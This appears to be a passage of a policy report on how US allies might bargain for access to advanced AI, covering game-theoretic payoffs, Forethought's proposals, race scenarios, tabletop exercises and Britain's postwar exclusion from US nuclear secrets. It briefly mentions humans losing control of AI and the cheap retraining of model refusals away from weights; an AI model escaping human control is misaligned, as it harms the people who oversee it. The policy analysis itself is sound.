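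The United States might well gain its lead even if an ally withheld key technology. Tom Davidson, who studies how advanced AI could concentrate power, told the European Center for Populism Studies, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that he considers software improvements the most politically destabilising route to faster AI progress. Better chips and new data centres take many months. If software alone could put the United States far ahead using the chips it already has, an ally that stopped selling lithography machines would be acting too late to prevent the lead.

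Still, withholding can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to prevent the lead. If *q* is the chance that it does, then withholding is worth 74 + 190*q*, which exceeds 90 once *q* passes about 8 percent. The threshold is this low mostly because the example leaves out retaliation. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects that the United States would answer an allied attempt to build a rival AI model with measures such as tariffs or cuts in intelligence sharing (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, 2026). If such retaliation reduced the ally's payoff from withholding by 50, the threshold would rise to about 35 percent. For South Korea or Japan, which rely on American forces against dangerous neighbours, the threshold could be much higher.

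### Why allies do better together

Acting together raises *q*. Suppose the United States could replace any one supplier but not all of them. An ally acting alone has no effect, so it does best to cooperate. All of the allies together can prevent the lead, so as a group they again choose between 264 and 90. Each would hold out if it were sure the others would. Fearon thought a few states could usually solve a pure coordination problem like this by talking to each other.

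The United States can make holding out together much harder by buying off one member. Suppose three equal allies share the example's totals, and supplies from any one of them are enough for the lead. If all three hold out, each gets 88. If the United States offers one of them all of today's 100, that ally ends up with about 117, including its third of the later 50, and the other two get about 17 each. So each has reason to sign first. A smaller group is safer when any member can break it. With only two allies, holding out gives each of them 132 and defecting at most 125, so the pair can stay together.

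Real suppliers differ in how much they depend on one another. No other company can replace ASML's machines, so the Netherlands might have a real chance of slowing an American lead alone, even if other suppliers defected. Many countries can host a data centre, so those that offer only land and electricity most need to act together and are the easiest to divide. A reader of Davidson's plan on Forethought's site asked whether middle powers would remain a bloc or drift into separate relationships with the United States. Leicht thinks that Britain, South Korea and Japan may prefer their bilateral deals to a joint allied AI project.

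### What a remedy has to do

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published that plan in 2026. In it, Davidson proposes that democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea help the United States beat China and use their leverage while they have it. He says they should first secure lasting access to the best models and, as a back-up, insist that any superintelligence refuse to help subjugate them. He thinks either would be enough. He wants middle powers to stay strong, though he also lists drawbacks.

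In the example, an ally can still enforce only 5 percent after the lead, and a remedy has to raise that to more than 22.4 percent. More bargaining power today does not do this and can even make things worse, because an ally with a better alternative will hold out for a larger total, while the United States still cannot credibly promise more than 150.

### Data centres and shares

Davidson first suggests that allies host secure data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their best models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that a country able to build a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years could ask for "access parity" in such a deal. Any model a company sells in the United States would then also go on sale in that country. Leicht would sign with the companies rather than the US government, because the government can reopen a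 deal over an unrelated dispute, as it did when it brought food safety standards into technology talks with Britain.

The companies have to obey American law, however. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts that in June 2026 an American order made Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Leicht replies that a company with contracts and chips abroad will lobby for its hosts, and that a cut-off which also hits American customers does not breach parity. He concedes that access to the most sensitive models would depend less on data centres and more on whether allies met American security standards, including on ties with China. His reply is strongest for ordinary commercial access, and while the companies still need the foreign capacity. Meanwhile, the host has sunk its land and power into a project whose returns someone else will divide, which economists call a hold-up problem.

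The host does have one source of leverage, since the chips are on its soil. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place a large number of chips in a jurisdiction it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. They doubt that politically acceptable amounts would be enough, because a stock of chips that is valuable now might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Such a country might also retake the chips by force, if it could do so before the host destroyed them. In the example, the hostage chips would have to be worth about 17 percent of the later gains (the gap between 5 and 22.4 percent), so allies would need to host a large part of American compute.

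Davidson also proposes that allies invest billions or even trillions in the leading AI companies in return for access guarantees. The ally would then own shares instead of relying only on a promise. If the companies captured all of the later 1,000, a stake of 17.4 percent would lift the ally from 5 to 22.4 percent. But an ally that buys its stake on the open market pays a price that already reflects the profits investors expect, so it would have to receive the shares as part of the payment for its supplies. Davidson hopes that AI companies will capture only a small part of the wealth from AI and that most will go to the owners of factories, expertise and brands. In that case the shares would be worth less and allied industry would be worth more.

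The United States could still tax, dilute or freeze foreign holdings. American shareholders would probably fight a measure that lowered the share price, but they would have little reason to fight one that affected only foreign shareholders. Leicht, discussing the use of stakes to pay for the social costs of AI, also objects that a government that owns part of an AI company has less incentive to regulate it.

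### A turn to China

Davidson argues that if the United States refuses access and China offers it, allies should be willing to sell their chips and equipment to China instead. He sees no other credible alternative to being "supplicants of the US", though he admits that politicians would not consider selling to China today.

The allies' threat to turn to China is hard to believe. American export rules already reach some chip equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings points out, so the Netherlands could not simply redirect its machines to China. Japan and South Korea would be arming the state they want protection from. If China took the lead, it would also struggle to make its promises credible, and it has no record of restraint towards these allies. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that alignment with either superpower does not guarantee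 access to its most advanced technology.

A more modest version of the Chinese option, in which allies download open-weight models, is more plausible. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, these models are now good enough for most business uses and cost a fraction of what American models do. A downloaded model gives an ally something it is sure to have, which a promise does not. But it offers little protection against a decisive lead, because an older model loses value as newer ones improve. The Chinese option therefore protects allies best if the American lead turns out to be moderate.

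### Switches that disable data centres

Davidson's most drastic proposal is that allies demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States withdraws access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wants a similar arrangement between the United States and China, in which each would control switches that destroy the other's newly built compute if their agreement broke down (80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). In the example, breaking a promise of 224 would gain the United States only 174, because the ally can enforce 50 anyway. An ally would therefore need the ability to destroy at least 174 of the later gains.

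An ally might not use the switch, because destroying the data centres would not restore its access and would invite retaliation from a far stronger state. An automatic trigger would remove that doubt. Patell and Guest compare such a trigger to the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which one party's complaint brought UN sanctions back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a trigger that nobody can stop could go off by mistake or because an enemy had fed it false evidence. The United States could also build new data centres without switches, unless building them set off the trigger.

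Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today. Kokotajlo's version seems more plausible than Davidson's because China could at least offer equal switches on its own data centres in exchange, while allies have far less compute to put at risk. Davidson regards the switches as a late measure, for when governments fully grasp what superintelligence would mean.

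### Models that refuse to subjugate allies

The back-up plan is to build the promise into the AI, with the United States designing its superintelligence to refuse any request to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. According to Davidson, in the optimistic case the United States would give up little by doing this, because it doesn't want to conquer its allies and would gain their cooperation. Patell and Guest describe a first step, which is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The specification would be a public signal even if officials could get round it.

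A real guarantee is much harder. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. Allies would have to check every powerful model they knew of and rule out secret ones. A model that would never attack an ally might still help build a successor that would, or invent a weapon for humans to use. Davidson concludes that a binding guarantee would require the United States to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, so that the country could not break its promise even if it tried. He compares verifying that the United States could not break its promise to predicting "who would win this civil war".

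His answer is to hand over control gradually, with no single moment at which humans lose the ability to take it back. Patell and Guest instead reply that a commitment may need to last only until others catch up or find another source of strength, and that it may not need to be certain. Adversaries who doubt that a decisive lead is possible need less reassurance to decide against attacking. Likewise, allies in the worked example cooperate without a guarantee if they think the chance of a decisive lead is below 30 percent.

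A refusal to attack would protect an ally's independence but would not give it a share of the gains, leaving it with its 5 percent. Davidson therefore also suggests training superintelligence to ensure that middle powers keep equal access to the best models, which would be a much larger concession for the United States.

All of these bargains are easier to strike early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could agree in advance to share power, since each would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of it to a 20 percent chance of having it all. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share. Allies have almost no chance of winning the race, so they can trade only what the United States needs to win it. Davidson urges allies to start now, by demanding to see the specifications of powerful models that the American government uses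 and by arguing that military AI should obey international law.

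## Scenario models and exercises about an AI race

In the bargaining examples, an ally's estimate of the probability of a decisive American lead is a given. Scenario writers try to work out where such an estimate might come from by describing how a race between the United States and China would go and what smaller states could do during it. Other researchers run exercises in which officials act out a crisis.

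### A race with three endings

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) derives the position of middle powers from a few assumptions about AI. It assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous AI development, and it focuses on the case in which AI takes over most AI research. It argues that the leader's advantage then compounds until it brings overwhelming military power, which means *b* is above zero in the simple growth model. Both superpowers understand this, so each tries to get there first, with heavy state support. If progress is predictable, or the leader fails to hide its programme, the state that is behind will see that it is about to lose for good and has one last chance to attack.

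The race can end with one superpower permanently dominating the world, with a major war, or with humans losing control of the AI, which could mean extinction. A last-chance attack by the country that is falling behind would be a preventive war in Fearon's sense. The danger of such an attack gives the leader a reason to keep its programme secret, which is awkward for its allies, because a US programme hidden from China is probably hidden from Japan and Germany as well.

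Middle powers cannot win this race and, according to the paper, probably cannot stop it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Britain and France could threaten to use nuclear weapons, but such a threat works best when both sides know where the line is and the first response can be small. Nobody can say exactly which training run would cross the line, and a nuclear response cannot start small.

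That leaves what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must also keep control of its AI and avoid a war with its rival. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower ignored its sovereignty.

### The wager in numbers

The chance that the wager succeeds is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps went well. As an invented example, suppose the United States wins the race with probability 0.6, keeps control of its AI with probability 0.8, avoids a major war with probability 0.8 and then respects its ally with probability 0.5. The chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.19. Even if all four probabilities were a fairly hopeful 0.8, the chance would be only 0.41.

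Because the factors are multiplied, making the smallest one certain raises the ally's chance the most. If American respect were certain, that chance would double to 0.38. Certainty that the United States would win raises it only to 0.32, and certainty about either control or peace only to 0.24. Respect is also the factor that an ally can most plausibly influence, by bargaining while it still has something to offer, although the leader may not keep its promise once it has the lead. An ally that spends all its effort on helping the United States win is therefore working on the wrong factor, unless it gets something lasting in return.

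Such help can also lower the other factors. If it raised the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, but made China desperate enough that the chance of peace fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the product would stay at about 0.20. Racing faster might also reduce the chance of keeping control.

Besides the access deals and built-in refusals that Davidson recommends, Forethought's plan calls for middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries and chip plants, which become more valuable as AI improves. It also advises those with nuclear weapons to keep forces that could survive a first strike. Chatham House points to the United Arab Emirates as a state that aligned itself with the United States from a position of strength. The UAE gave up on full technological independence and used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data centre project. This gave it access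 to advanced models, but its experience does not yet show how the United States would treat a partner it no longer needed.

### Staying neutral or pressing for a halt

To compare the wager with the alternatives, we must also count the cases in which China wins. Suppose China wins whenever the United States does not, and has the same chances as the United States of keeping control and avoiding war. The table also includes invented probabilities that each winner would respect the middle power's independence.

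| Middle power's choice | US respects it if it wins | China respects it if it wins | Chance of staying independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back the United States | 0.5 | 0.1 | 22% |
| Stay neutral | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Press for a halt, fail, and annoy the United States | 0.4 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Press for a halt, fail, and be treated as an opponent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Press for a halt and succeed | – | – | 90% |

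Neutrality does about as well as the wager on the United States because it trades some American goodwill for some Chinese goodwill. When the two amounts are equal, as here, backing the United States is better only if it has more than an even chance of winning. A major war or an out-of-control AI would hit neutral states and allies alike. The table also leaves out that South Korea or Poland, if neutral, would lose American protection against dangerous neighbours long before anyone won the race.

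Pressing for a halt can make sense even if it will probably fail. If failure would only annoy the United States, the attempt is worthwhile once its chance of success passes about 5 percent. If failure would lead the United States to treat the ally as an opponent, the threshold is about 18 percent. A middle power acting alone is unlikely to have even a 5 percent chance.

The team behind the model later proposed a way for middle powers to reach it together. Their treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with states outside the treaty, then impose sanctions and full economic isolation if those states kept pursuing dangerous research. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia easily meet the output threshold but have only about 9 percent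 of the world's population, so they would need India or several other large countries to join. The team also admits that trade penalties may fail once a superpower thinks total victory is close.

### Allied diplomacy in *Europe 2031*

The most detailed story about allies in an AI race is *Europe 2031* (2026), by a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. They do not present it as a prediction and wrote it partly to alarm European governments. In the story, the United States makes the Netherlands stop selling older chipmaking machines to China in 2028. Other EU members offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return. A year later, Washington rations frontier AI by country because compute is scarce. Most of Europe is put in the second tier and loses half its allocation from American cloud companies. The EU votes on its strongest trade retaliation but falls short of the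 required majority. By 2031, the White House demands control of ASML, and Europe has to choose between becoming an American protectorate, siding with China and declining alone.

In this story, the alliance becomes tighter but less voluntary. Europe depends more on the United States each year, while China uses cheap credit to pull it away. Europe fails mostly because its states don't act together, much like the three allies in the bargaining example who each had reason to sign first. *Europe 2031* therefore recommends that a small coalition of European states join with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and others to trade their hold on the supply chain for access to frontier models.

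The two scenarios differ on how long that hold would last. In the 2025 model, the superpowers replace foreign suppliers within a few years, so a coalition would have to make its deal almost immediately. In *Europe 2031*, ASML is still the bottleneck of the whole race, and the Dutch keep their leverage but become a target because of it.

In June 2026, the month the scenario appeared, the United States barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, reporting suggests that the order was a fast legal way to force a wider pause and was not aimed specifically at Europe. In the scenario, access also vanishes overnight, but three years later and because of a shortage.

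### Who sits at the table in the exercises

In tabletop exercises, people make decisions as a crisis unfolds, so these exercises could show how allies might behave without knowing how it will end. But the best-known ones don't include allies. In Intelligence Rising, a strategic simulation game (Gruetzemacher and Avin, 2025) that began in 2018, players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Years of play have produced lessons about races, but the game cannot show what Britain or Japan would do.

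RAND, an American research institute, has a larger programme. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players per two-hour session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of one scenario, in which everyone plays an adviser to the American president. The players learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, within 12 months. Then an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government help.

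The players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant cutting short the government's normal procedures. Allied consultation is slow and would presumably be among the first procedures cut. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Allies might welcome such an understanding, but the two superpowers could also reach it without consulting them.

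*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, all American allies. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. Their government had backed the model's developer, so they had some leverage over the company. A second round removed that leverage by adding an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials debated whether to share intelligence with only a few trusted partners or more widely, even with potential adversaries, and they found international negotiations too slow to help. The exercises are of little use for understanding an American lead, because the developer in the scenario was one of the officials' own companies.

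NATO teams had a similar difficulty in an exercise on AI-enabled hybrid attacks, which combine cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation. Players in Poland and others who joined from home struggled to coordinate across time zones, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank. An observer thought they fell short of what a real crisis would require. If allies cannot agree quickly when they all want the same thing, a joint refusal to supply the United States would surely be harder. Practice would probably help allies work across time zones, but it would help less when their interests conflict.

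The AI Futures Project's exercise, based on its AI 2027 scenario, covers the race itself and sometimes includes other states. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players, in which each 30-minute round represented a few months and dice decided the AI's values. In another session, by one player's account, the United States proposed a pause, and China could not win even Brazil over to a counterproposal because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. When China sought a pause, it had nothing to offer a United States determined to go on. Europe was represented in that game, but the player's lessons don't mention any European move.

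Taiwan did become more important in that game when missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, because each month of its chip production was then larger relative to the remaining compute. A supplier can therefore regain leverage in a war that destroys existing compute.

In both the American and European RAND exercises, officials had trouble judging claims about AI. The Americans had to decide whether to believe the company, and the Europeans had only the developer's account of the risks. An ally trying to estimate the American lead from outside would know even less, and could easily commit too early or too late.

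### Slower progress and several leaders

The wager makes sense only if one state can win everything. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) vary that assumption in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, whose five scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or several lead. Each scenario has two endings. One ending is a plateau in which Europe gains ground. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines three questions to get eight possible worlds: whether AI reaches superintelligence or progresses more slowly, how easily rivals can copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing. A decisive lead is likely only in the worlds where superintelligence arrives and is hard to copy.

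If several states or companies lead, an ally can switch suppliers and does not depend on a single patron. In the 2025 model, middle powers would still lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated large parts of their economies, even with weaker AI. Segal notes that many middle powers hope spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it, but doubts that their wider ambition to control their own AI is realistic.

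In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike objects that the scenario's advice depends on five premises. AI must transform economies within years, the best models must stay well ahead, they must be very profitable, countries that use them must gain more than they pay, and Europe must be able to compete in robotics. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. The premises are probably somewhat correlated, so the real figure should be higher, and suddenly losing access to the best models would hurt Europe even if some premises were false. The objection is stronger against the scale of the proposed response. To host 15 percent of the world's AI compute by 2031, Europe would need about 55 gigawatts of capacity, up from 2 today, and more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024.

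Frederike also doubts the guarantees that Europe would get in exchange. In the scenario, Washington halves Europe's allocation as a routine response to scarcity, when a guarantee would be hardest to honour. The proposed coalition partners would also compete with Europe for the same chips.

The Centre for Future Generations looks for policies that would help in all five of its futures. The policies in its *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and using AI to defend critical infrastructure. These measures would be useful to an ally whether or not the United States pulls far ahead, and they do not require the ally to bet on one superpower.

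### What invented futures can show about governments

A scenario can expose an unstated assumption in an argument, such as that the winner would be kind to its allies. Because its writers choose the events, it doesn't show how likely they are. Agreement between scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not all independent. Juijn worked on both the five futures and *Europe 2031*, which was also inspired by AI 2027 and informed by strategic advice from Leicht.

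Exercises add real people, but the designers still decide how fast AI improves and who may act. Players also don't lose an election or a war when they choose badly. The findings about slow coordination and poor information are probably the most reliable, because the officials who took part already had those problems in their work. Exercises are much less reliable for predicting whether a government would break a treaty.

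Scenarios can also change what governments expect. Frederike attended closed meetings after *Europe 2031* appeared and saw the discussion move within weeks from how Europe could become sovereign to how it could secure American frontier models at any cost. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* instead describes a split between people who want Europe to speed up and people who fear for its safety and sovereignty. If Frederike is right about those meetings, the prospect of a large American lead pushed some Europeans towards deeper dependence on the United States, which is close to bandwagoning.

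Researchers could test this more directly with an exercise that gives several allied cabinet teams the same crisis. They could tell a randomly chosen half of the teams that the American lead will be decisive and the other half that rivals will catch up within a year, then compare what the teams offer Washington and what they hold back. Predd and colleagues found that beliefs about a lasting advantage mattered to American players, but those players had formed the beliefs themselves, so other differences between them may explain their choices.

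## Britain's exclusion from US nuclear secrets and its return, 1943–1958

The United States has already shut an ally out of a decisive technology, the atomic bomb, that Britain had helped to create. Britain started serious work on a bomb before the Americans did, merged its project into theirs during the Second World War, and lost access to American nuclear secrets in 1946. It then built its own bomb, and in 1958 the United States began sharing nuclear secrets with it again.

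The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. It fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage, since the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 without a bomb. But nobody in London knew how long the monopoly would last, and ministers had to judge how far they could rely on American promises in the meantime.

### A merger on American terms

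In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need far less uranium than scientists had assumed. A government committee concluded in July 1941 that such a bomb was feasible, and Britain set up a project code-named Tube Alloys. President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October. Churchill took until December to answer, and the two projects stayed separate.

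Within a year the American project had overtaken the British one. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to bring to a merger. By then the leading American science officials had decided they could manage without British help, and they soon stopped sharing most of the important information. British planners estimated that a bomb project of their own would take about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel during the war, so they advised approaching the Americans again.

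Roosevelt and Churchill restored the partnership in August 1943 by signing the Quebec Agreement. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. In return, Churchill let the president decide Britain's fair share of any post-war industrial benefits. Scientists doing research would exchange information freely, but the committee would have to approve any sharing of information about the large production plants.

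Britain used its right of consent once, when Churchill approved the bombing of Japan on 1 July 1945 without consulting his cabinet, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. A British representative formally recorded the decision in Washington three days later. Because Britain agreed, the episode does not show whether a refusal would have stopped the Americans.

### Promises that Congress had not seen

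In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses of atomic energy should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments chose to end it. After Roosevelt died seven months later, American officials could not find their copy of the agreement and had to ask London for a photocopy. The missing copy eventually turned up among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently filed there by someone who did not know that Tube Alloys was the British codename for the atomic project.

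In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation". A State Department summary, Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how they soon disagreed over its meaning. Truman said that it covered only basic science and that nobody had told him he was promising help with atomic energy plants. Attlee answered that Britain had given up its own wartime work and deserved help in resuming it. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain.

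British plans for nuclear independence made the Americans warier. In December 1945 Attlee's ministers authorised a reactor to produce plutonium. According to Arneson, American officials then doubted whether they should help build such reactors in a country so exposed in a future war. By preparing to lose access to American nuclear secrets, Britain probably made that loss more likely.

In August 1946 Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act*, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. It barred exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on secret data about weapons or their materials to benefit a foreign nation, friendly or not, faced up to 20 years in prison, or possibly death if the aim was to injure the United States. Only treaties and agreements that Congress or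 the Senate approved later could override the Act, so the wartime promises to Britain had no force against it.

Britain's exclusion had several causes. In February 1946, while Congress was debating the atomic energy bill, Canada arrested members of a Soviet spy ring, and the case implicated a British physicist, Alan Nunn May. The military wanted exclusive control of the weapons, and the Truman administration hoped to use the monopoly as leverage with the Soviet Union. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, argued that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary but that the law could prolong the lead in science.

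Most members of Congress also did not know they were breaking a promise, because Roosevelt had kept the agreements secret. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement. His claim is hard to weigh, since he was being polite to a prime minister and the spy scandal would still have happened. But secrecy clearly made the promise easier to break. An ally that accepts a private assurance of access to American AI would run the same risk.

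### Why ministers chose a British bomb

British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, so they went home with much of the knowledge that the 1946 Atomic Energy Act was meant to protect. They still had gaps, such as how to work plutonium metal, and Britain did not have the money to fill them.

In October 1946 the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, objected that the economy could not afford £30–40 million over five years for a uranium enrichment plant. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, won the argument. One of the scientific advisers present recalled on television 36 years later that Bevin had said, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The official minutes are worded more mildly. On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers approved the development of atomic weapons. Dalton and Cripps were absent,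 which *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history of the decision, says was no coincidence.

Attlee wanted a British bomb mostly for security. In August 1945 he had written that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was a bomb "on another great city". When ministers decided to build one, NATO was still more than two years away, and the official historian Margaret Gowing, quoted in *What's the Context?*, judged that Britain had to make its own bomb to be sure of having a deterrent. Ministers also wanted room to bargain. In November 1946 Attlee told Bevin not to let the Americans think that "we cannot get on without them". Pride mattered less than Bevin's remark suggests. A commentary for the British Academy found almost no trace in the cabinet papers, from the 1940s onwards, of the view that a great nation should never trust its security to others.

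The McMahon Act only partly explains why Britain built its own bomb. Ministers had approved the plutonium reactor eight months before the Act became law, and Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that he took a British bomb as already agreed. Exclusion from US secrets probably made a likely decision certain and the programme more expensive. The Attlee government hid a budget of £100 million from Parliament. The public learned of the programme only in May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned atomic weapons in a list of arms under development and refused to say more (Hansard, 1948).

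### Giving up the veto

Senior members of Congress learned of the consent clause in May 1947 and were appalled that a foreign government could veto American use of the bomb. The American programme was also running short of uranium, while Britain was building up a stockpile under a temporary arrangement that split new ore equally between the two countries.

British ministers wanted the veto partly because Britain would be open to reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe, according to Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the defence secretary's note of a meeting in November 1947. This is a clear example of the fear of entrapment. Britain badly needed long-term American aid, and at the same meeting Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who led the Foreign Relations Committee, said he would feel bound to propose conditions on it if Britain did not give way on the veto and the uranium.

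The two governments and Canada reached an understanding on 7 January 1948. They called it a modus vivendi, an informal arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Robert Lovett told Congress what the United States had gained:

- The wartime agreements lapsed, including the British veto.
- The United States would receive all the ore from the Belgian Congo, the main source, for two years.
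- Britain would run down its stockpile of about 3,200 tons to little more than it needed for current operations.

The British negotiators had cabinet instructions not to ship any uranium. Lovett said they changed their minds after hearing that nobody in the West could feel secure if American bomb production fell short. In exchange, Britain got access to information in nine agreed areas, as far as the McMahon Act allowed. "We stand to learn more than we give," Lovett told the committee. Arneson later confirmed that the United States shared less in practice than Britain wanted.

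Britain had thus traded a material the Americans still needed for access that the United States could narrow whenever it liked. A Dutch or Korean government that sold chipmaking machines or memory in return for a loosely worded promise of AI access would be making a similar trade. But Britain had a reason besides weakness to accept, since more American bombs also made it safer from the Soviet Union.

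The lost veto mattered in late 1950, when Truman seemed to suggest that he might use the bomb in the Korean War and Attlee flew to Washington. Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) shows Truman promising that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain, and refusing to put this in writing because a man's word was either good or it wasn't. His advisers had recommended making no commitment that restricted the United States. The next day, the advisers replaced the promise with a public statement that the president wished to keep the prime minister informed. American officials asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own.

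### Drawing closer to the United States

The ministers who were building a bomb in case America abandoned Britain also worked hard to keep America in Europe. Two weeks after the modus vivendi, Bevin called in Parliament for a union of Western European states. Britain signed a defence pact with France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in March 1948 and pressed Washington to join a wider one, which led to the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

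Britain also let American B-29 bombers use its airfields from July 1948, during the Berlin blockade. The first could not carry atomic bombs, but later ones could, and their presence made Britain an obvious Soviet target. Only six months earlier, Britain had given up its veto over American use of atomic weapons. Britain regained a small part of that veto in 1951 and 1952, when the two governments agreed that using the bases in an emergency would be a matter for "joint decision" in the circumstances of the time. The agreement covered only bombers flying from Britain and did not define "joint decision".

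Exclusion therefore did not loosen the alliance as a whole. Britain lost access to the most important military technology of the time, yet within three years it had signed a treaty tying itself more closely to the United States. The Soviet threat is the main reason, much as Walt's theory predicts. British ministers saw their own bomb as insurance in case the treaty failed, but they still wanted the treaty.

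### The slow return of cooperation

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the US nuclear monopoly and cost the secrets that Congress was guarding some of their value. American and British officials discussed a closer partnership that autumn. The talks collapsed in February 1950, when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to Moscow. In October 1951, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* permitted limited exchanges after a presidential finding and notice to Congress, but still barred sharing bomb designs.

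Britain tested its first bomb off north-west Australia in October 1952. Four weeks later the United States tested a 10.4-megaton hydrogen bomb, hundreds of times more powerful than Britain's. Britain was again years behind, and it still had only ten atomic bombs in 1955. Churchill's government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb as well. According to a British Academy chronology, his military chiefs warned that the United States might start a "forestalling" war against the Soviet Union, and they thought that having a hydrogen bomb would let Britain deal with both powers on better terms. So Britain now also wanted the bomb to gain some influence over the United States, its protector.

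The Suez crisis of 1956 then showed how little influence Britain had. Britain and France invaded Egypt without telling Washington, the Soviet premier threatened them with rockets, and American financial pressure forced Britain to withdraw. Harold Macmillan, who became prime minister in January 1957, set out to repair the relationship with the United States.

| Date | Event | What the United States did next |
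|---|---|---|
| August 1949 | First Soviet atomic bomb | Opened talks, which failed after Fuchs's arrest |
| October 1952 | First British atomic bomb | Kept bomb design closed |
| August 1953 | Soviet test of a partly thermonuclear bomb | Allowed sharing for war planning and training in 1954, but not of bomb design |
| May 1957 | British thermonuclear test, at 30% of the planned megaton | Changed nothing at once |
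| 4 October 1957 | Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite | Eisenhower promised Macmillan on 24 October to seek a change in the law |
| 8 November 1957 | British hydrogen bomb of 1.8 megatons | Congress changed the law on 30 June 1958 |

The Mutual Defence Agreement came into force on 4 August 1958, twelve years after the McMahon Act. It allowed the two countries to exchange information on weapon design, and it led Britain to depend on American missiles to carry its warheads.

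### British weapons or Soviet progress

The dates do not fit very well with the view, which British governments liked to hold, that Britain had regained access by building the bomb. The 1952 test brought no access to bomb design for more than five years, and Eisenhower made his promise 15 days before Britain first exploded a megaton hydrogen bomb. The promise came 20 days after Sputnik, which showed that Soviet rockets might soon reach American cities. Once the United States could no longer count on its own safety, it had more use for an ally's scientists and bases.

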